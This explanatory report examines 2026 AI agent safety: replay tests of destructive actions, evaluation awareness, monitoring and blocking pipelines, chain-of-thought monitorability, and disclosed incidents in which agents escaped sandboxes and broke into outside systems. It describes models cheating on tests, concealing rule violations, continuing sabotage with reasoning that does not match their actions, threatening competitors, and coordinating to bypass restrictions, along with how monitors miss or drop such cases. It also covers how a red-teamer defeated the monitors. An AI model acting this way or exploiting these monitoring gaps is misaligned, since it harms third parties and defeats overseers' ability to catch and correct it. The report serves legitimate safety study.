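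The other test replays real sessions. Anthropic found internal Claude Code transcripts in which a model had behaved destructively, for example by deleting files or stopping jobs without permission. It cut each transcript off just before the destructive action, had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each choose the next action, and used another AI model to judge whether that action was destructive. Mythos Preview chose destructive actions less often than Opus 4.6, but the difference depended heavily on which model had produced the transcripts.

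A transcript is in the test only if one of the models went wrong at that exact point, so on a replay that model is likely to go wrong there more often than the other, even if both are equally reckless overall. Anthropic used transcripts from both models, and Mythos Preview did better on both sets, so it is probably the less destructive of the two, though the test does not show by how much.

Both models behaved destructively in fewer than half of the replays, even though every transcript had originally ended in a destructive action. An agent may therefore handle a situation well several times and then do damage in the same situation.

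A model can cheat less often than an older one and still have a high rate of cheating. Anthropic gave models coding problems that had no legitimate solution, to see whether they would cheat. *Section 4a*, a set of online notes on the system card, gives the values from the card's charts. Mythos Preview, the newer model, cheated on 37.5% of the problems, compared with 45% for Opus 4.6. Instructions that discouraged cheating lowered the rate to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

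### Continuing sabotage that has already begun

Mythos Preview did worse than its predecessors in one outside test. The testers used it as a research agent inside a simulated AI company and checked whether it would sabotage AI safety research. It never did so on its own initiative. They then gave it transcripts in which it appeared to have already taken small steps toward sabotage, and let it continue. Anthropic reports that an early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6.

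The testers also checked whether the model's output matched its written reasoning. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its output did not match its reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. Since the early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases, it did so with mismatched reasoning in about 8% of all cases, compared with roughly 0.15% for Opus 4.6. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have had trouble with many of these cases.

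The testers pointed out that a real agent would first have to begin the sabotage itself, which they never saw it do. Anthropic was disappointed by the result but considered it a fairly narrow weakness. The result still matters for long sessions, because an agent reads its own earlier steps before choosing the next one.

### Why tests before release missed the problem

Anthropic admitted that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff. Its main behavioural test before release was an automated audit like the one in the 24-hour review, with about 1,150 scenarios and 2,300 sessions. The scenarios covered attempts at misuse, opportunities for misbehaviour and ordinary work.

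The audit's difficulty with long sessions mattered because the incidents happened in long sessions on networked computers. In a long simulation, the auditing model has to invent the output of every command and keep it consistent. A real computer also contains things that a scenario writer wouldn't think to include, such as a forgotten password, a colleague's running job or a tool that has stopped working. Mythos Preview tended to get around restrictions when it met obstacles of this kind, so a simulation without them would leave out much of what causes the behaviour.

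Rare behaviour can also go undetected in 2,300 sessions, as it could in the shorter review. Deliberately provoking the model makes the audit more likely to catch such behaviour, but the audit uses only provocations that its designers have thought of.

During training, an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts showed that the model occasionally got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut. It also gained access that its environment was meant to block, and instructions not to do this did not always stop it. Anthropic was concerned but could not tell whether this would carry over from training exercises to real work, where much the same behaviour later appeared.

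Anthropic has since connected some audit sessions to real, isolated computers, which can hold copies of the company's internal code. Some scenarios now continue real sessions in which a model behaved recklessly. These additions make the audit more realistic, but they skew it towards failures that have already happened. A future model that is equally reckless in different situations would appear safer than it is.

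Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude from Mythos Preview that control cannot depend mainly on tests before release. They would rely more on releasing a model in stages, monitoring its use, handling incidents and renewing its authorisation regularly. Anthropic's experience supports this view, since it discovered the worst behaviour in monitored use. But someone still has to use the model first, and the early users of Mythos Preview were exposed to a risk that nobody had measured.

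### Later models and other developers

In June, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour in tests as slightly worse than Mythos Preview's, roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.8's, and better than that of all other earlier Claude models. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. In one example from internal work, it tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review. In another, it reported that a production release was healthy without checking properly.

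In April, the more capable model was also better behaved, so it was the safer choice for the same work. Users who moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 could not count on that benefit.

With Mythos 5.1, in September, Anthropic kept its August risk rating of low, which does not directly measure how often a model is reckless.

The system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, has separate sections on sandbox escapes and on the model's tendency to publish harmful content in public software registries. Both behaviors resemble incidents from the spring. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with the company that the risk from misalignment was still low.

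Milder forms of the behaviour have persisted. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered these cases much less severe than the intrusions into outside systems it had disclosed over the summer.

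Anthropic's models are harder to compare with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI has described individual incidents of the same type, such as the agent that split a login token to get it past a scanner. But comparing rates from the companies' internal use would mean little, because their staff give agents different tasks and permissions. A fair comparison needs the same test for every model, and Anthropic's open-source audit tool, Petri, comes closest to providing one. Anthropic used it to run the same 362 investigations on an early version of Mythos Preview and models from several developers, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges. Mythos Preview ranked at or near the top on the safety measures.

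However, this result provides little evidence about reckless actions. Petri's main measures include deceiving users, flattering them and helping with misuse, but none specifically covers damage done while using tools. Petri also simulates all its users and tools, so it shares the weakness that caused Anthropic's own audit to miss the problem.

### When a model treats a situation as a test

All these tests are less informative if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. The model may mention this awareness in its output or written reasoning, or may show signs of it only in its internal activity.

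Anthropic trained a model to translate Mythos Preview's internal activity into ordinary language. In about 29% of the conversations in Anthropic's audit, the translations suggested that Mythos Preview had considered that it might be in a test but hadn't said so. Like the rates of reckless action, this figure depends on whether conversations or single responses are counted. Of single responses, 7.6% showed awareness of a possible test, spoken or unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. For comparison, Anthropic found signs of awareness in only seven of about 2,700 responses from real Claude Code sessions.

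Anthropic uses a different measure for newer models, in which an AI investigator examines the model's internal activity during each audit transcript and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

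The rise from 35% to 43% is meaningful, but the 43% can't be compared with Mythos Preview's 29% because the two figures use different measures. The 29% counts any conversation with signs of unspoken awareness, while the newer measure counts only those where the awareness affected the model's choices. Mythos Preview might have scored well below 29% on the newer measure, in which case the real increase would be larger than 14 percentage points.

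A model that knows it is being tested might behave the same way regardless, so awareness alone does not make a test useless. As cheema objects, the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Anthropic did investigate this in an early version of Mythos Preview, by suppressing the internal signals associated with being tested and repeating the audit. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly in helping users with harmful requests, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Even then, the model behaved better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without any suppression. This suggests that the original audit made Mythos Preview look somewhat better than it was, but not enough to change its ranking.

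The same may not be true of the newest model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, in an environment with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when one extra line at the start of the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, so peralice calls the result very tentative. If it holds up more widely, a low rate of cheating in an obvious test would be poor evidence about real work.

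Studies of other developers' models show that recognising a test can make a model's behaviour worse as well as better. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* describes a 2025 study in which OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found that a model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned that it was being evaluated. Google DeepMind's researchers later found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial, and that it behaved unethically more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking contest. A test can therefore exaggerate a risk as well as hide it, so a developer cannot correct the results simply by raising its estimate of the risk.

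Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Shortcuts or hidden goals

Anthropic is fairly confident that the incidents with Mythos Preview were attempts, at least loosely, to complete the assigned task by unacceptable means. It does not believe that any version it tested was pursuing a hidden goal. A model that takes shortcuts is most dangerous when something blocks its task, so users can roughly predict when to watch it, whereas a model with a hidden goal might cause harm at any point and would have a reason to avoid being watched.

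Most of the evidence fits Anthropic's explanation. Whenever the model got around network restrictions in training, it used the access only to complete its task. Monitoring of internal use found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term deception. Training is also a plausible cause. Anthropic compared the model before and after the later stages of training and found that cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour had increased most, while concealment and destructive actions had declined modestly. In some cases, it found training examples that had directly rewarded the unwanted behaviour.

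Another experiment suggests that haste contributes to destructive actions. Anthropic's researchers strengthened various internal signals in a model just before it took a destructive action. Signals associated with calm and relaxation made it deliberate less and do damage more often, while those associated with frustration, paranoia or perfectionism had the opposite effect. These results fit haste better than a secret plan, because pausing to think would make a hasty model safer but would not necessarily do so for a model with a secret plan.

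Some behaviour is harder to explain as a shortcut. The model published details of its sandbox escape, which the task did not require, although this may have been an excessive attempt to prove success. The cover-ups are more troubling because the model showed internal signals associated with concealment and manipulation while hiding its violations. In one training episode, it used macros after being told not to, then added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The translated signals referred to fooling a checker, but its written reasoning did not.

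This evidence shows that the model can deceive, but not that it has a goal beyond the task. Hiding a violation can be part of the shortcut if the model expects a grader to reject work that breaks the rules. The internal signals are also ambiguous. Anthropic warns that its translations can include invented details. When the classifier blocked a step in Claude Code, signals associated with secrecy and breaking policy appeared, yet the translations suggested the model regarded its workaround as legitimate.

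A test by the company Andon Labs shows that an agent can treat others badly while pursuing only the goal it was given. An earlier version of Mythos Preview ran a simulated vending-machine business against other AI models, with instructions to maximise its profits or be shut down. It made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut them off unless it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also knowingly kept a shipment for which the supplier had not billed it. Its predecessors, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, were less aggressive and did neither of these things.

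The main weakness in the case against hidden goals is that much of it rests on not having found any. Anthropic searched for them using some of the tests that had missed the reckless actions. Outside testers saw no spontaneous sabotage, but warned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would notice.

Anthropic has some evidence that Mythos Preview would find it hard to misbehave at random but rarely enough to escape detection in testing. The company asked the model to take a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, in 1% of cases. Over 4,000 attempts, the model should have done so about 40 times. It did so 18 times when the instructions included a method for making random choices, and never when it had to devise a method itself. The model could still wait to misbehave until it saw a sign that it was no longer in a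 test. When the outside testers asked it to distinguish records of real use from imitations, it was right 78% of the time.

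## What monitoring and blocking catch

Tests before release can miss rare behaviour, so developers also monitor what their models do in real work. A harmful action comes to a person's attention only if the monitoring system checks the record of it, flags it as harmful, and keeps that flag when discarding false alarms. Anthropic has published figures for each of these steps.

### From a record to a reviewer

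In April 2026, Anthropic used two AI monitors, both based on Claude Opus 4.6, to review its staff's use of agents after the fact. An output monitor read the agent's individual responses, including its written reasoning. It covered all responses with written reasoning in the most common agent programs, and 5% of those elsewhere that showed signs of tool use. A full-context monitor also read what led up to each response, such as the user's instructions. Anthropic ran it on everything the output monitor flagged and on the samples described earlier (a quarter of the tool-using steps in the common programs and 0.2% of other tool-using traffic).

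A monitor that reads only a sample of an agent's steps is less likely to miss a long session entirely than a short one. If an agent takes 20 steps and the monitor has a 25% chance of reading each one, it will read at least one of them 99.7% of the time. With a 0.2% chance per step, that falls to 4%.

Most flags are false alarms, so a second stage filters them. It discarded 95% of the full-context monitor's flags, and a summarising tool then picked out the most worrying of the rest, about 30 a week. Including the output monitor's cases, researchers read about 50 sessions a week.

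The system did not cover most evaluations or reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns a score for each. Anthropic had a separate monitor for training. In a test, its main component detected about 90% of a set of realistic cheats often enough to count them as a severe problem. But Anthropic warned that the monitor might miss incidents like those seen in internal use if they were rare in training.

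By August, the full-context monitor was using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, but the sampling rates had not changed. According to Zvi's blog post about the August risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), about half of the text from the common agent programs passed through this monitor at some point. The passages Zvi quotes from the report show that coverage still excluded some work other than coding, some employees, and some use of Anthropic's most sensitive computing clusters.

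Zvi objected to predictably exempting any kind of activity from monitoring, and suggested giving every output a small random chance of review. Anthropic did sample 0.02% of all traffic, though not consistently. At the end of August, Anthropic said the main gap in its monitoring had been evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had also added a real-time classifier to its riskier training environments, in addition to the wider monitoring described earlier.

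### Catch rates

Anthropic tested its two monitors on different material, so their results cannot be compared directly. These are some of the April figures:

| Monitor | Material | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Synthetic harmful reasoning | 72% |
| Output | Reasoning about secret side tasks, selected for stealth | 96% |
| Output | Ordinary internal traffic | 1.2% |
| Full-context | Real transcripts involving recklessness or security risk | 5 of 7 |
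| Full-context | Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Full-context | Secret side tasks that Mythos Preview completed | 93% |
| Full-context | Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

To produce the synthetic reasoning, Anthropic took a model that rarely refuses requests and told it to play a malicious character doing high-stakes work, such as coding or safety research. The output monitor flagged 72% of the results. It sometimes missed cases in which the character considered a harmful action and then decided against it. Missing such a case does no immediate damage, but it leaves a warning sign unnoticed, and Anthropic wanted to catch the clear cases.

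The seven real transcripts are more relevant to everyday use, and people had often noticed the problem in such sessions without the monitor's help. But with only seven transcripts, a monitor with a true catch rate between about 30% and 96% could plausibly catch five. An earlier version of the monitor, which gave its verdict without reasoning first, caught six.

The newer version did better on most of the larger tests. For example, it caught 93% of the secret side tasks that Mythos Preview completed in one simulated system, up from 70%. But it also flagged 1% of ordinary traffic, up from 0.3%, which means about three times as many flags to review.

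The results were much worse against a skilled attacker. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system. The newer monitor largely withstood about three-quarters of the medium-effort strategies, but caught almost none of the attacks that used the best one. Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses and said it already knew of worse ones. It thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit them unless told about them, and admitted that its protection relied significantly on secrecy.

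Anthropic also expects repeated attempts to make detection more likely. A model that attempts something harmful once would probably try again, and a single catch can start an investigation. If a monitor has an independent 72% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one of two.

To support this, Anthropic considers a model that has n good opportunities to do harm and takes each one with probability p. The chance of exactly one attempt is

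n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

The probability of exactly one attack is highest when p = 1/n, and even then it is only about 37% if n is large. Anthropic concludes that the model would more likely than not attack either never or at least twice.

However, the same calculation gives a 37% chance of no attack and only a 26% chance of two or more. If such a model attacks at all, there is about a 58% chance that it does so only once. With a lower p, attacks are rarer but even more likely to be single attempts. Anthropic doubts that a model could choose its rate this precisely. Still, when one action is enough to cause the harm, the chance of catching a single attempt matters most.

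### Flags that never reached a reviewer

Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs from Anthropic's computing cluster, apparently by mistake. The monitoring system flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic believes the second stage probably dropped them because it focuses on the scenarios in the company's risk assessment, such as a model stealing its own weights. An accidental deletion doesn't fit those scenarios well, even though it clearly goes against what the user wanted. Anthropic said it would like the system to report such cases.

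Any system with so few reviewers has to set priorities. Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts a week and the monitor flags 1% of them, or 10,000. A filter that removes 95% of those leaves 500, ten times as many as Anthropic's researchers read in a week.

Suppose also that 100 of the million transcripts contain real harm. If the monitor catches five in seven, it flags 71 of them. In a small test, Anthropic's second stage kept four of five planted transcripts, and at that rate 57 of the 71 would remain among the 500. Reviewers who picked 50 of the 500 at random would see about six harmful transcripts. If the cases were sorted by severity instead, reviewers would see more of those the company ranks highest and fewer of the rest.

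Zvi reports that by August a stricter second stage was cutting false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that it also discarded most of the real cases in two of Anthropic's tests. In the example, this would leave a manageable 54 or so false alarms, but at most 35 of the 71 harmful transcripts. In April, Anthropic was regularly changing the filters without measuring how many real cases each change lost.

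An organisation that copies this design should rank cases by its own likely losses. A hospital, for example, would put a mass deletion of records near the top and leave the risk of a model stealing its own weights to the developer.

User reports can catch some of what monitoring misses, since people tend to notice when their compute jobs disappear. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that uses reasoning models to look for signs in users' responses that a model has done something wrong. The method can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for, but only if the user notices and reacts.

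### Blocking actions before they take effect

A flag can also arrive too late. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applied safety methods from industries such as aviation to a generic AI developer reconstructed from public documents. One concern was that a 30-minute monitoring delay is long relative to how fast agents act. An agent taking 120 actions an hour would take 60 more before anyone responded.

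Claude Code's auto mode avoids this delay because its classifier checks shell commands and other risky steps before they run. Some risk remains, as Anthropic warned its partners.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of online notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports that in the test that replayed sessions from just before a destructive action, Mythos Preview chose a destructive action in 18–25% of replays, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. If a hypothetical classifier stopped 80% of these, Mythos Preview would still do damage in about 4–5% of these situations.

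Some risk remains partly because the classifier has to judge what the user has authorised. If a user asks an agent to clear out old files, deleting a folder may be what the user wants. But the folder may also hold a colleague's work, and the classifier may not be able to tell this from the request and the command.

False alarms also limit how strict a classifier can be. Suppose it checks 1,000 commands, only one of which is harmful. If it wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless commands, it interrupts about ten of them for the one harmful command it might stop. A developer can make the classifier more lenient to reduce interruptions, but it will then let more harmful commands through. False alarms are less disruptive in after-the-fact monitoring, because they take up a reviewer's time but don't stop the agent's work.

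Anthropic was more confident in blocking as a defence against recklessness than against a determined model. For the catastrophic scenarios in its April risk assessment, Anthropic expected its sandboxes and blocking classifiers to reduce the model's chance of success only slightly. It had not tested these defences against those scenarios, and thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one defence because the model had got past earlier versions during harmless tasks. But blocking also makes a harmful plan harder to carry out without alerting the after-the-fact monitors.

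Some blocks work without judging what the agent or user intended. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, which slows any attempt to copy a model's weights, whoever is behind it. A second employee must approve access to the weights. Automatic tests check that new code does not break basic security rules, for example by connecting two computers that should stay separate.

Anthropic also reviews code before adding it to its shared codebases, and in April both people and a Claude model did this. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems. Zvi inferred from the August report that people no longer did most of the reviews. Another weakness, according to Carlucci and colleagues, is that reviewers judge each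 change separately, so a series of reasonable exceptions can gradually loosen a company's security without any single change looking dangerous.

A block can also stop working without anyone noticing. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 until April 2026, classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from about 50,000 outside contractors who rate the models' answers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. These classifiers targeted misuse rather than reckless agents, but any blocking system can fail this way. An organisation can guard against such failures by regularly sending the classifier a harmless test command that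 it should block.

### OpenAI's monitoring

In July 2026, OpenAI said it had paused access to a long-running model after seeing failures in internal use that its tests had missed. It restored limited access only after improving the model's alignment, adding the session-level monitor described earlier and giving users more control.

By October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its flagship models. Outside testers had found gaps in its earlier monitoring. Anthropic's monitoring system in April did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations.

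Even with full coverage, where a monitor reads every record, the monitor may fail to recognise harm, which makes it hard to compare models by their flags. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The simplest explanation is that Astra behaves better, and OpenAI's other alignment tests support this. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that OpenAI had found Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor.

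Fewer flags don't necessarily mean that a model misbehaved less, because the monitor may have caught a smaller share of its misbehaviour. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitor flags 90 of them. If the monitor flags 45 of Astra's tasks, Astra may have misbehaved in 50 tasks with the same 90% catch rate. It may also have misbehaved in 90 tasks, almost as often as Sol, with a catch rate of 50%.

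Transformer reported that OpenAI would probably not catch Astra if it performed badly on purpose. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that the model was already doing this on safety-related tasks it disliked. OpenAI regards the model's alignment as the main protection against harm and monitoring of the model's reasoning as an additional layer.

### Why monitors depend on readable reasoning

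Modern models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning can reveal the purpose of an action when the action alone does not. For example, an agent that deletes a log file may be freeing up disk space or hiding a mistake, and the command is the same in both cases. The reasoning may also reveal a plan before the agent has done anything harmful.

Anthropic does not assume that a model's written reasoning is complete. Researchers have found many cases in which models leave out unflattering reasons for what they do. Anthropic claims only that a model needs to write out its steps to solve many hard problems. If a plan does not appear in the text, the model has to work it out internally, which limits how complicated the plan can be. To check whether the text contained a hidden code, Anthropic also replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics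 problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, which suggests that it relied on the ordinary meaning of the words, at least in mathematics.

Anthropic's monitors also caught many secret side tasks that the agent did not openly admit to. When Anthropic removed direct mentions of the side task from the reasoning, the output monitor still flagged 97% of the cases. The full-context monitor caught 97% of attempts at secret side tasks when the agent had written reasoning and 94% when it had not, so the share it missed doubled from 3% to 6%. The researchers had assigned the secret tasks in these tests, and a model with its own reasons for secrecy might be harder to catch.

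Training can make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes behaviour that scores well more common. If the grader can see the reasoning, it may give a lower score to a model that openly plans to cheat. The model may then learn either to stop cheating or to cheat without writing about it. Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning hidden from the grader.

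In April, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the scoring code see Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and technical problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the safety research group Redwood Research counted this as at least the second independent error of its kind and argued that checking 100 random examples of what the grader received would probably have revealed it. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 will miss all of them only about once in 4,000 tries. But the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding an earlier error, which affected fewer than 0.01% of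 episodes.

Zvi quotes new estimates from the August risk report of 5.1% for Mythos Preview, counting the exposed episodes that Anthropic used for training, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He describes these as lower bounds. Anthropic admitted that it had believed almost all such leaks were removed before it found more. In April, Anthropic had stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the underlying software, partly to prevent this kind of exposure.

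The effect of this exposure on Mythos Preview is uncertain. In one test of secret side tasks, the model avoided detection about 3.8% of the time when writing long reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. According to Zvi, Anthropic came to believe that the exposure had substantially reduced how well monitors could read the model's reasoning. Redwood Research agrees that the errors reduced confidence in the reasoning, but its researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that they are the main cause of the problem. He points out that Anthropic's models sometimes do their thinking in the visible answer, which graders are supposed to see. Training on these answers may also shape how the models write their private reasoning.

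Monitoring can create a similar pressure even when the grader never sees the reasoning. If a developer changes its training whenever a monitor detects bad behaviour, it may end up with a model whose bad behaviour the monitor no longer detects. Zvi argues that the only way to avoid this is to use the monitor purely as an emergency alarm. Anthropic is less strict. It does not train directly on the monitor's verdicts, but when monitoring reveals a problem, it looks for the cause and builds separate training exercises to correct it. This lowers the risk of teaching the model to hide, and ignoring the monitor's findings would be hard to justify. But some pressure remains, because what developers fix still depends on what monitors detect.

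OpenAI's newest results suggest that models' reasoning may not stay readable. The Stack reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI warned that similar declines in future models would probably soon make it much less confident that its current monitoring could detect many forms of misaligned behaviour. Astra also had more control over what its reasoning contained, and OpenAI is studying whether it can reverse this in later models. It is also testing defences against models that can misbehave without writing out their reasoning, and investigating alternatives such as monitoring a model's internal activity.

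## What happened when agents acted unnoticed: the incidents disclosed in 2026

A monitor can catch harm only in the work it covers. In the first seven months of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests that the companies weren't watching closely, and the companies found out days or months later.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to exploit a software vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August explained that the agents used this service to post messages to each other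 and to reach the internet.

Agents began leaving notes for each other during training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some agents had used the service to get online.

On 8 July, agents working on ExploitGym reached the internet again. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to their exercises, and they found login credentials that some of its users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems, ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also misused a customer's account at a storage company and a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. The agents did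 this across separate runs, building on each other's discoveries. The activity continued until 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Much of the intrusion served no purpose, even as cheating. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents had already worked out the correct flag from the test's public code. They had also read that the test checks how an agent found the flag, so they kept looking for a way to pass that check, although OpenAI's version of the grader did not include it. Some agents recognised that they might be going too far. One noted that its task covered an assigned target rather than an outside company, and that the attack was arguably unauthorised. Another paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, and a fellow agent then posted "GO" on the message board with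 a six-minute deadline.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in late May one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the message board and others getting onto the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the weaknesses it knew of and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents got back onto the internet the next day.

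OpenAI said that the leaders handling the July response had not known about the message board or understood its importance. So the company had alerts, but nobody connected them. If staff had stopped the test on 27 June and kept it off until they understood what the agents were doing, they would have acted two weeks before the first intrusion into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's responders did not realise that their own models were involved until 20 July, when, after another alert, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

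### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and within a day had found three intrusions across six runs.

In each case, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a flag. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The prompt also did not limit where the model could look for the flag. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

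In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic called the most serious impact it had identified. The model worked out in every run that the company was real, but this never led it to stop.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it about an hour later. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's database.

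In the third intrusion, an internal research model that could not reach its assigned target scanned about 9,000 other targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the system as real and unrelated to the exercise.

The review had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting records for outside investigators. Among them was a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The exercise came from the same partner, and its prompt contained the same false statement about the internet. According to OffSeq's *Widened scan turns up fourth rogue Claude cyber incident*, the model retrieved stored passwords, changed account settings and reached personal data on a third party's system. Anthropic wrote in its own summary that the model broke in after failing to abort its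 task.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from training and from tests unrelated to security. It reported on 9 September that a first scan had picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity. This is fairly strong evidence against another large intrusion, but it depends on the first scan, which excluded 98% of the transcripts, and on one Claude model's review of other Claude models' work.

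Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, does not measure the chance that an agent with internet access attacks someone, because the total covers all runs in which a model could have obtained access. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, where every run had a working connection, 9 of 43 runs went out of bounds, a rate nearly 5,000 times as high. The institute also counted any unsanctioned action, not only break-ins.

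### The false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic published more cases from its evaluations and internal use. Besides the form submissions and evaded restrictions mentioned earlier, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own browsing tool. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies.

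Anthropic did not name the organisations, but the Philadelphia Police Department identified itself. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the part of Anthropic's account that confirms the main facts. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It landed on a page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to write that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

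The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported, citing the police, that the tip was dated 18 July, that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and that the company told the department on 7 October. No investigator followed up the tip because a spam filter had caught it, but the department still called the delay unacceptable. The article also lists the White House among the organisations affected, apparently by mistake, since Anthropic wrote that it had briefed the White House about the cases.

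### How long discovery took

| Case | When it happened | When the developer found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7–9 days |
| Anthropic's first three intrusions | April at the earliest | 24 July | 12–16 weeks for the earliest |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | January | August or early September | 6–8 months |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

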